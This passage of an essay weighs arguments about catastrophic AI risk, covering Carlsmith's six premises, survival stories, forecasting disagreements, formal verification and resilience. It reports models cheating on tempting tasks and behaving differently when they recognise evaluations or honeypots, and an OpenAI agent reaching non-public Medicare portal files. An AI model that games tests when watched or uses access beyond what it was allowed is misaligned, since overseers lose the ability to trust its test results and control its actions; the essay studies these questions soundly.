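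The calculation assumes that a breakdown is equally likely at every step. Yudkowsky and Soares would reject that assumption, because the AI could not win before the last step, and taking small steps does not reduce a risk that arises only there. The calculation also covers only the first dangerous system, although each later one would also be dangerous and bring new chances of failure. But if the first one turned out well, it could help people check the next.

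The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, accepts that people could not outwit an AI as far ahead of them as a parent is of a five-year-old. But it finds the book weakest on whether a laboratory might stumble into superintelligence overnight. If that could happen, there is no time to wait for clearer evidence. Otherwise, people can learn from each generation of models, and they already know much more about how AI might be dangerous than they did five years earlier. The reviewer doesn't think Yudkowsky and Soares prove that waiting is too risky.

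Yudkowsky argues that caution doesn't require proof. If there is a 50% chance that a plane will crash on takeoff, he says, the airline should ground it first and let the engineers investigate afterwards. This is a good reason for caution if the risk from superintelligence is that high, but it doesn't show that the risk is anywhere near 50%, which is what critics mostly dispute.

The good behavior of current models hasn't reassured everyone who has studied them closely. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), adapted from a document written for Anthropic's staff, describes most current language models as pretty well aligned, and evhub would probably trust the considered values of one of them, Claude 3 Opus, over those of a typical person. But evhub remains very worried about future models. These views are consistent if the difficult part of the problem hasn't appeared yet,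 though anyone who says so should also say what evidence would change their mind.

### Do tests still give a warning?

Small steps help only if people can see a model's faults, and people mostly look for faults by testing. In November 2026, Uzay Girit, Kaivu Hariharan and Leni Shor had AI agents explore 19 tests of alignment and 36 tests of capability. METR's *Notes* page reports that recent models can increasingly tell the two kinds apart. They often notice that the setting looks fake, or that the task is a honeypot, a trap that gives the model a chance to misbehave.

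A model that recognizes a test might behave well only during the test. Suppose that one model in ten has a dangerous fault, that a test catches 90% of faulty models, and that sound models always pass. A model that passes then has only about a 1% chance of being faulty. If faulty models recognize the test and it catches only 20% of them, a model that passes still has about an 8% chance of being faulty. That is close to the 10% chance before the test, so the developers would learn little from the good result.

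There is some evidence that models behave differently when they recognize a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two Claude models a task that tempted them to cheat, with and without a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behavior. The line reduced Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but reduced its predecessor Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. Peralice calls the result very tentative, since it came from a couple of days' work on a single task. Fable 5.2 also cheated less than Fable 5.1 without the line, so some of its improvement was probably real.

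Anthropic has also found signs that its models' awareness of being tested affects their choices. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, the document that describes its safety tests. Investigators used tools that read a model's internal states, and in 43% of the audit transcripts an AI judge connected the model's awareness of a test to a concrete choice. The figure was 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. As cheema objects, the system card gives almost no indication of whether this awareness made the model's behavior better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, readers can't tell how far to discount the test results.

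OpenAI researchers found a gap in the opposite direction. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks, in safety tests and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for did. Correct and incorrect descriptions of the test's purpose moved the results substantially in opposite directions.

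The two sets of results may be compatible, because the line that peralice added also hinted at what the benchmark was measuring. Hsu and Arnesen's finding is partly reassuring, because models that were hiding bad behavior from testers should have done better in the tests than in real use, and these six did not. But the finding also suggests that a score depends partly on what the model believes the tester is looking for. That makes tests less reliable as warnings, since they could miss bad behavior or overstate it, and the case for small steps relies on tests more than on anything else.

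### Eighty-four days

Real incidents can also reveal faults, and they show how a model behaves outside a test. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent was researching the cost of public health care in Australia on a government website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the national health insurance system. Coker (2026), in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, reports that the agent accessed non-public files as well as public ones. Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026) reports that neither OpenAI nor the government has found evidence that the agent reached patients' records.

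The delay matters more here than the damage. The Australian government learned of the breach after 84 days, and Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken too long. Even then, the two sides disagreed about what the agent had done. OpenAI said it had reached combined health statistics and the names of internal files. Albanese said it had also written files to an internal server, and investigators were still trying to establish in late September whether this was true. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes emails and texts that show delays by the government too.

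If the length of the tasks that agents can complete doubles every 3.6 months, as METR estimated in November, it grows by about 70% in 84 days. People could therefore still be investigating one generation of agents when companies are already using a considerably more capable one. Critics who expect people to learn from each failure before the next step have to show that people can learn fast enough.

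But the breach is weak evidence that people couldn't respond faster. It did little known harm, so it was less urgent than a failing power grid would be. A law could require companies to report such incidents within days. If OpenAI knew about the breach early, it chose to delay, and companies could choose differently. If much of the time passed before anyone there noticed what the agent had done, the problem is harder, because a company can't report a breach it doesn't know about.

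### What a proof can protect

Defenses can improve quickly too, and software security has produced the best evidence against Slavic pessimism. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) described a project with a company called Theorem. Claude wrote mathematical proofs about the security of 123 open-source software libraries, collections of code that other programs use, and found bugs that had escaped notice for years. Such proofs used to require years of expert work, but this project took a few weeks.

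A proof that a program won't crash covers every case at once, while a tester can try a million inputs and still miss one that causes a crash. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that Claude's proofs cover any input smaller than 64 megabytes, at 239 points where a test program feeds data into a library. A separate program, the proof checker Rocq, confirmed each proof, so nobody has to trust Claude's reasoning.

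This is one of the few defenses that don't get weaker as the attacker gets smarter. If no input of that size can crash a program, a superintelligence can't find one either. People with AI tools can now make some software far more secure than Cegłowski thought possible, so his webcam is a worse example than it was in 2016.

But the guarantee applies only to a mathematical model of one kind of computer running one task at a time, and it doesn't rule out other bugs in the libraries. An attacker could still target the hardware, the code outside the proof, or an employee with a password.

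Proof is also much less useful for correcting an AI's goals. In 2009, a team proved the correctness of seL4, the core of an operating system. The team's own account, Trustworthy Systems' *The Proof*, warns that a formal proof establishes exactly what its writers stated, "not necessarily what you mean or what you want". It is easy to state "this program never crashes" in mathematics, but nobody knows how to state "this system will not harm people" precisely enough to prove it. This is the problem Cegłowski raised in the half of his argument about solving ethics.

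### Preparing for failures nobody predicted

Narayanan and Kapoor want policy that doesn't depend on predicting what a superintelligence will do. They argue that governments can't estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe well enough to base policy on it, so they should favor measures that would help in many possible futures. They call this approach resilience, which means preparing before harm occurs so that society can limit the damage and recover, for instance by strengthening computer security and not letting everything depend on one company or system.

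Nielsen uses fire as an example of a danger that people reduce without having to make every source of it safe. They make buildings out of materials that burn slowly, install alarms and sprinklers, and pay for fire departments. As of 2014, the United States spent more than $300 billion a year on fire safety. These measures work whether a fire starts from a match, a faulty wire or something the architect never considered. Similar measures for AI would work even against a system from a careless company, whereas one developer's success at building a corrigible system doesn't protect anyone from another developer's failure. Nielsen expects many organizations would build less guarded systems whatever safety measures were available.

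However, he doubts that defenses will keep up by themselves. A superintelligence could speed up the discovery of dangerous technologies along with useful ones, while many defenses need the cooperation of a whole society and so can advance only as fast as its institutions. Causing harm can also be much easier than preventing it, as with fire. Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that the same AI would speed up defense, as AI did for the 123 libraries. That reply is strongest for software, where a repair can reach millions of computers in days, and weaker for buildings, hospitals and laws.

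Unlike a fire, a system that wanted to avoid correction could also look for weaknesses the defenders had overlooked and wait until they were busy with something else. Resilience would still make an attack harder and give people more time, which could be enough against a system that makes mistakes. It would help much less against a system that people already depended on too much to switch off.

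## How likely the conclusion is when the steps are combined

Five plausible steps can lead to an improbable conclusion, because all five have to be true. If each step has a 70% chance of being true, given that the earlier ones are true, the chance that all five are true is about 17%. Several philosophers have tried to quantify the danger from AI. Their figures are guesses, but the calculations show which disagreements matter most.

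### Multiplying six premises

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) divides the argument into six premises about the period up to 2070. Carlsmith wrote the report at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk. The argument is about AI systems that beat the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as research or persuasion. These systems also make plans and understand what they could gain from having power over people, but they don't have to be superintelligent.

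| By 2070 | Chance, if the rows above are true | Chance that everything so far is true |
|---|---|---|
| People can build such systems at a feasible cost | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build systems that won't seek power in unintended ways than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
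| They permanently take power from nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

By an existential catastrophe, Carlsmith means an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity, which need not involve extinction.

He gives the premise about difficulty only a 40% chance because strong selection against power-seeking during training might do much to prevent it, and tests should reveal many faults unless the AI hides them. He is more pessimistic about the trillion dollars of damage, since he expects the least cautious companies to use risky systems anyway and pressure the rest to follow. But a trillion dollars is only about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, and he thinks people might well respond to such a disaster with recalls, new laws or even bans before they lost control completely.

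In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. His first two premises have since become much more likely, because companies already sell agents that plan and act, and they compete to make them more capable. If both premises were certain and his other figures stayed the same, the combined probability would be about 10%. The remaining disagreement is about whether developers can give AI the right aims and whether people can correct their failures, and the evidence on both is much more mixed.

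### Why the answer changes so easily

If each of the six premises had a 90% chance of being true, their combined probability would be 53%. At 70% each it would be 12%, and at 50% each it would be 1.6%. Two people could agree that every premise is probably true and still disagree about whether catastrophe is likely. Carlsmith's own low and high estimates for the premises give totals from about 1% to about 40%, and he admits that his best guess varies between 1% and 10%, depending partly on his mood. His 5% estimate is too rough to treat as a measurement, but it is still a reason not to dismiss the danger.

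Multiplying the chances of the separate steps gives too low a figure if people forget that the steps are connected. Suppose there is an even chance that powerful AI is hard to control. If it is hard, there is a 90% chance at each step that training produces a power-seeking AI, that this AI does great damage, and that people then fail to stop it. If it is easy, each of those chances is 10%. Each outcome considered alone has a 50% chance, and multiplying those three figures gives 12.5%. The correct answer is 36.5%, because a power-seeking AI would be strong evidence that control is hard, which would make the other two outcomes more likely.

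Carlsmith avoids this mistake in principle by asking how likely each premise is if the earlier ones are true. But he warns that in practice it is hard to imagine having really learned that they are true. Someone picturing a world where AI has already done a trillion dollars of damage may still be thinking about the world as it is today.

People also dislike giving any step a probability close to 0% or 100%. If someone never goes above 90%, multiplying six steps gives at most about 53%, and multiplying twelve gives at most about 28%, however good the evidence is. Yudkowsky calls this error the multiple-stage fallacy. But the same caution can also make the result too high. If a step has a 1% chance and someone gives it 10%, that step alone makes the result ten times too high.

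A disaster could also happen if one or more of the six premises were false. For example, someone might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, even without a strong incentive. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for such cases. He doesn't count disasters in which AI gives power to the wrong people, or ones that involve no power-seeking.

As a check, he restated the argument with only three premises and again got about 5%. He doesn't think this proves much, since he was already used to thinking in terms of the original six. Shorter arguments can also obscure how many things have to go wrong, because one premise can combine several of them.

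### Counting the ways to survive

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), in *AI Survival Stories*, start from the other end. They list the ways humanity could survive and ask how likely each is to fail:

- Technical plateau: the science is too difficult, so nobody ever builds extremely powerful AI.
- Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research that would lead to it.
- Alignment: extremely powerful AI exists, but its goals keep it from destroying humanity.
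- Oversight: people can reliably detect and disable any system that wants to destroy humanity.

Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail, so the chance of destruction is the four chances of failure multiplied together, each on the assumption that the earlier ways have already failed. Cappelen and colleagues work this out for several imaginary people. The first four columns of figures give the chance that each way succeeds:

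| | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Humanity is destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Believer in alignment | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Believer in a ban | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

They think the strong optimist is overconfident, because each way of surviving faces serious difficulties. For instance, companies are spending enormous sums on making AI more powerful, and a ban would have to hold even though every country would gain by breaking it. They conclude that the danger is significant, perhaps at least 5%. If there is an 80% chance that a plateau of either kind saves us, there is a 20% chance of extremely powerful AI. The total risk then stays below 5% only if alignment or oversight would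 work more than 75% of the time.

The advantage of this method is that optimists have to defend their view too. It is easy to find a weak point in a detailed story of disaster, but anyone who expects humanity to survive is also relying on a story about the future, and that story may have weak points.

Working backwards doesn't remove the problems with multiplication. Someone who knew nothing about AI and assigned 50% to each item would get 1.6% from Carlsmith's six premises and 6.25% from the four ways to survive. The second answer is four times as high only because the list is shorter.

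The two methods also cover very different periods. Cappelen and colleagues consider the next few thousand years, and oversight looks much less reliable over such a long period because small risks add up. A 0.1% risk each year comes to about 5% over 50 years but 63% over a thousand. The researchers expect dangerous new abilities to get ahead of safety methods repeatedly, even if AI helps with safety. That is plausible for the next few decades, but nobody can say whether it would still be happening a thousand years from now.

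The philosopher Leonard Dung suggests combining the two methods because they tend to err in opposite directions. Survival stories probably leave out some ways to survive, which makes the estimated risk too high, while arguments like Carlsmith's leave out other routes to disaster, which makes it too low. He therefore treats the first estimate as an upper limit on the risk and the second as a lower limit. If the lower limit came out above the upper one, at least one of the estimates would have to be wrong.

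Dung gives a world with many superhuman AIs as an example of a way to survive that Cappelen and colleagues left out. Even if several of the AIs had bad goals, any one of them might not be strong enough to defeat all the others, just as no single human has been able to destroy humanity. In their reply, Cappelen and colleagues accept this as a fifth way to survive. If half of the AIs shared human aims and all bargained peacefully, people might get about half of the world's resources. But the AIs might fight instead, and the bad ones might find it easy to destroy humanity even if the good ones objected.

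Cappelen and colleagues agree that their method gives an upper limit, but they doubt that the limit is far too high. They compare the method to listing the reasons a friend might skip a party, such as illness or a canceled babysitter, where the real reason will usually be on the list. This comparison is too reassuring, because we know from experience why people skip parties and have no such experience of superintelligence. The lower limit is also uncertain, because Carlsmith's 5% is a minimum only if his figures for the six premises aren't too high.

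### Which steps the case can do without

Much of the public argument in 2026 was about whether an intelligence explosion was coming. In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (2026), the economist Noah Smith says that nearly every AI safety discussion he hears in San Francisco centers on this question, and that he increasingly doubts it is the right one to discuss.

Smith summarizes both sides. The writer Ramez Naam argues that AI can still automate only short pieces of AI research, and that further progress will take exponentially more computing power and money. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas find that progress has accelerated but that each unit of it has become more expensive. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects AI to improve at AI research as suddenly as it did at mathematics, because in both fields people can check the results and give AI thousands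 of rounds of practice.

Someone could agree with Naam about all this and still think that superintelligence is dangerous. Carlsmith's six premises don't mention an intelligence explosion, and he doesn't think the argument depends on one. He describes how control could fail even if AI improved gradually. Safe systems might cost more or do less than risky ones, so careful companies would lose business to careless ones. The failures would then grow more severe, even though everyone could see them, because nobody had fixed their causes.

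The argument for danger may not require superintelligence. Cappelen and colleagues imagine millions of AIs, each about as capable as a person, that run large parts of the economy and many weapons systems. If these AIs came into conflict with people, their numbers could make up for their lack of superintelligence.

An explosion would still increase the danger, because people would have less time to notice and correct mistakes. If q is the chance of an explosion, a the chance of catastrophe with one, and b the chance of catastrophe without one, then

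P = q · a + (1 − q) · b

Suppose there is a 30% chance of an intelligence explosion, and the chance of catastrophe is 30% if one happens and 10% if it doesn't. The total chance of catastrophe is then 16%. A critic who proved that no explosion could happen would lower it to 10%, which is a real improvement but still worrying. To make the danger negligible, the critic would also have to show that catastrophe is very unlikely without an explosion, and arguments about the speed of AI research alone can't show that.

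The argument depends much more on whether AI has the goals its developers intended, and whether people can correct it if it doesn't, than on how fast AI improves. If powerful AI had the intended goals, a would-be dictator could still use it to seize power, but that is a different danger with different remedies. If people could reliably correct any AI that went wrong, bad goals would still cause accidents and perhaps great harm, but people would stay in charge.

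The philosopher Dan Williams reaches a related conclusion from the skeptical side in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (2026). He considers the view that AI will automate AI research within a few years, quickly become superintelligent, and then transform the world very fast. He is broadly sympathetic to what he calls responsible skepticism, which accepts that AI is improving rapidly and that machines could in principle do whatever human minds do. But he thinks the best skeptical arguments show at most that believers are wrong about speed and scale, and that none of these arguments is decisive. He concludes that skeptics have to admit the believers might be right, and that this possibility should weigh heavily in collective decisions.

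Williams is right that "slower than you think" doesn't mean "never". But the three claims he examines are about what AI will be able to do, not what goals it will have, so someone could accept all three and still expect a wonderful future. Speed also matters more than his contrast between speed and direction suggests, because it affects how many mistakes people have time to correct.

### Should a persuadable person trust the argument?

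Cegłowski distrusts long chains of reasoning more generally because he is, in his words, "an incredibly persuadable person". He learned this in his twenties, when he often drove home at night through the forests of Vermont, listening to a radio show about conspiracy theories. He would arrive terrified, or stop under a streetlight, convinced that a UFO was about to abduct him. He gets the same feeling from stories about superintelligence.

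He takes his defense from *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, an essay by Scott Alexander on Slate Star Codex. When he was young, Alexander read Immanuel Velikovsky, whose books rewrote ancient history, and found him obviously correct. He then found the rebuttals obviously correct, and then the rebuttals to the rebuttals. This stopped only when he noticed that other cranks were just as convincing as Velikovsky and contradicted him. Alexander concluded that he couldn't judge arguments about ancient history, so he accepts what professors of archaeology say and ignores clever arguments against it.

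According to probability theory, how much a convincing argument should raise a listener's confidence in a claim depends on how well she can tell true claims from false ones. Suppose she gives a claim a 5% chance of being true and then hears an argument that convinces her. If arguments for false claims convince her as often as arguments for true ones, she has learned nothing and should stay at 5%. If arguments for true claims convince her three times as often, she should go up to about 14%, and if they convince her ten times as often, to about 34%. On a subject where nobody can check the answer, she may have no idea how reliable her judgment is.

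This is a sound warning against becoming certain of doom after reading one brilliant book, but it also applies to reassuring arguments. If Cegłowski can't trust his judgment of Bostrom's argument, he has the same reason to doubt his judgment that the example of Hawking's cat is convincing.

A listener who ignores all the arguments also needs another basis for her beliefs. Alexander could rely on the archaeologists because they mostly agree with one another, but AI researchers disagree about superintelligence, and several of the field's pioneers take the danger seriously. She is therefore left with whatever she thought beforehand, which may just be that strange things don't happen. Alexander himself reserves this defense for notoriously deceptive arguments in fields he knows little about. He otherwise trusts his own reasoning, and he went on to help write *AI 2027*.

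In MIRI's reply, Graves argues that a crankish look counts for little once someone has heard the arguments. This is clearest with a mathematical proof. If a man in a robe hands a mathematician a proof, the robe stops mattering once she has checked every line, but it is still some evidence about whether to believe him if she can't follow the proof. The argument for danger falls somewhere in between, because anyone can now look at experiments on whether AI systems cheat or resist correction, but nobody can yet check what a superintelligence would do. The supporters' appearance should therefore count for little on the parts that experiments can test, and somewhat more on the rest.

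Carlsmith has examined the argument more closely than most people, but he still has doubts of this kind about his own judgment. The future he describes feels to him like "a very specific way things could go", and he suspects that such visions are usually wrong. Most of the people he discusses it with are friends and colleagues who are worried about AI, and he expects this to distort his judgment in ways he can't fully correct.

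### The believers' track record

The outside view has become less favorable to skeptics since 2016. The journalist Dylan Matthews attended a conference in 2015 where AI risk dominated the conversation, and wrote an article worrying that it was distracting people from helping the poor. In *The AI people have been right a lot*, he says he dismissed the subject partly because only a small community took it seriously, and he assumed that computer scientists and insurers would already be responding if the danger were real. He now thinks those groups were bad at predicting AI or had little incentive to try, and he gives the small community's forecasts much more weight. Matthews works for the organization formerly called Open Philanthropy, so he is no longer an outside observer.

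Williams gives a more precise example from a 2022 forecasting tournament. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record of prediction, gave only a 2.3% chance that by 2025 an AI would do well enough to earn gold in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. An AI did so in July 2025. Anyone who had said 50% would have given the actual outcome about 22 times as much probability as the superforecasters did.

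That is a bad miss, but it is only one question, and people remember the most embarrassing ones. The question was also about what AI can do. Believers who correctly predicted rapid progress deserve more trust about further progress, but their success is much weaker evidence about whether a superintelligence would have bad goals. Matthews makes a similar distinction when he says his mistake was dismissing the possibility that AI would be hugely important, not failing to share the believers' exact view of its dangers.

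### When the two sides compared notes

That tournament also found that experts and general forecasters disagreed widely about AI's threat to humanity. To find out why, the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, brought together 22 people from the two sides in April and May 2023. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the institute's 2024 summary, reports that the concerned group, all experts in the field, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, while the skeptical group, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%.

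Neither group had moved far toward the other by the end of their discussions. Vox's *Why can't anyone agree on how dangerous AI will be?* (2024) reports that they still disagreed mainly about the long-term future and which side has the burden of proof. Josh Rosenberg and colleagues later wrote about the study in a journal article, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025), whose subtitle refers to "the limits of adversarial collaboration".

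The two groups' estimates differ by a factor of more than 160, but their disagreement about each step could be much smaller. Over six steps, an average of about 76% per step gives 20%, while an average of about 33% gives 0.12%. The groups could therefore end up that far apart even if neither found the other's view of any single step absurd. This may be one reason the discussions changed so little, since someone who moved toward the other side on one step would barely have narrowed the gap.

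*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) cites a study by Severin Field which found that experts disagree partly because some know the main safety arguments better than others. Field also found that experts fell into two camps, one seeing AI as a tool people can control and the other as an agent they can't. Unfamiliarity with the arguments may explain much of the disagreement among AI experts in general, but it can't explain why the 22 participants still disagreed after weeks of hearing each other's best arguments.

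The study took place before AI agents could do much and before any of them had broken into another organization's computers, so its participants might give different answers today. The two groups' answers were much closer when the institute asked about the next thousand years and about a wider range of harms, including a large fall in population or very low well-being. The skeptics gave a 30% chance and the concerned group 40%. Much of their disagreement was therefore about how soon AI could do such harm and how bad it would be, more than about whether it could happen at all.
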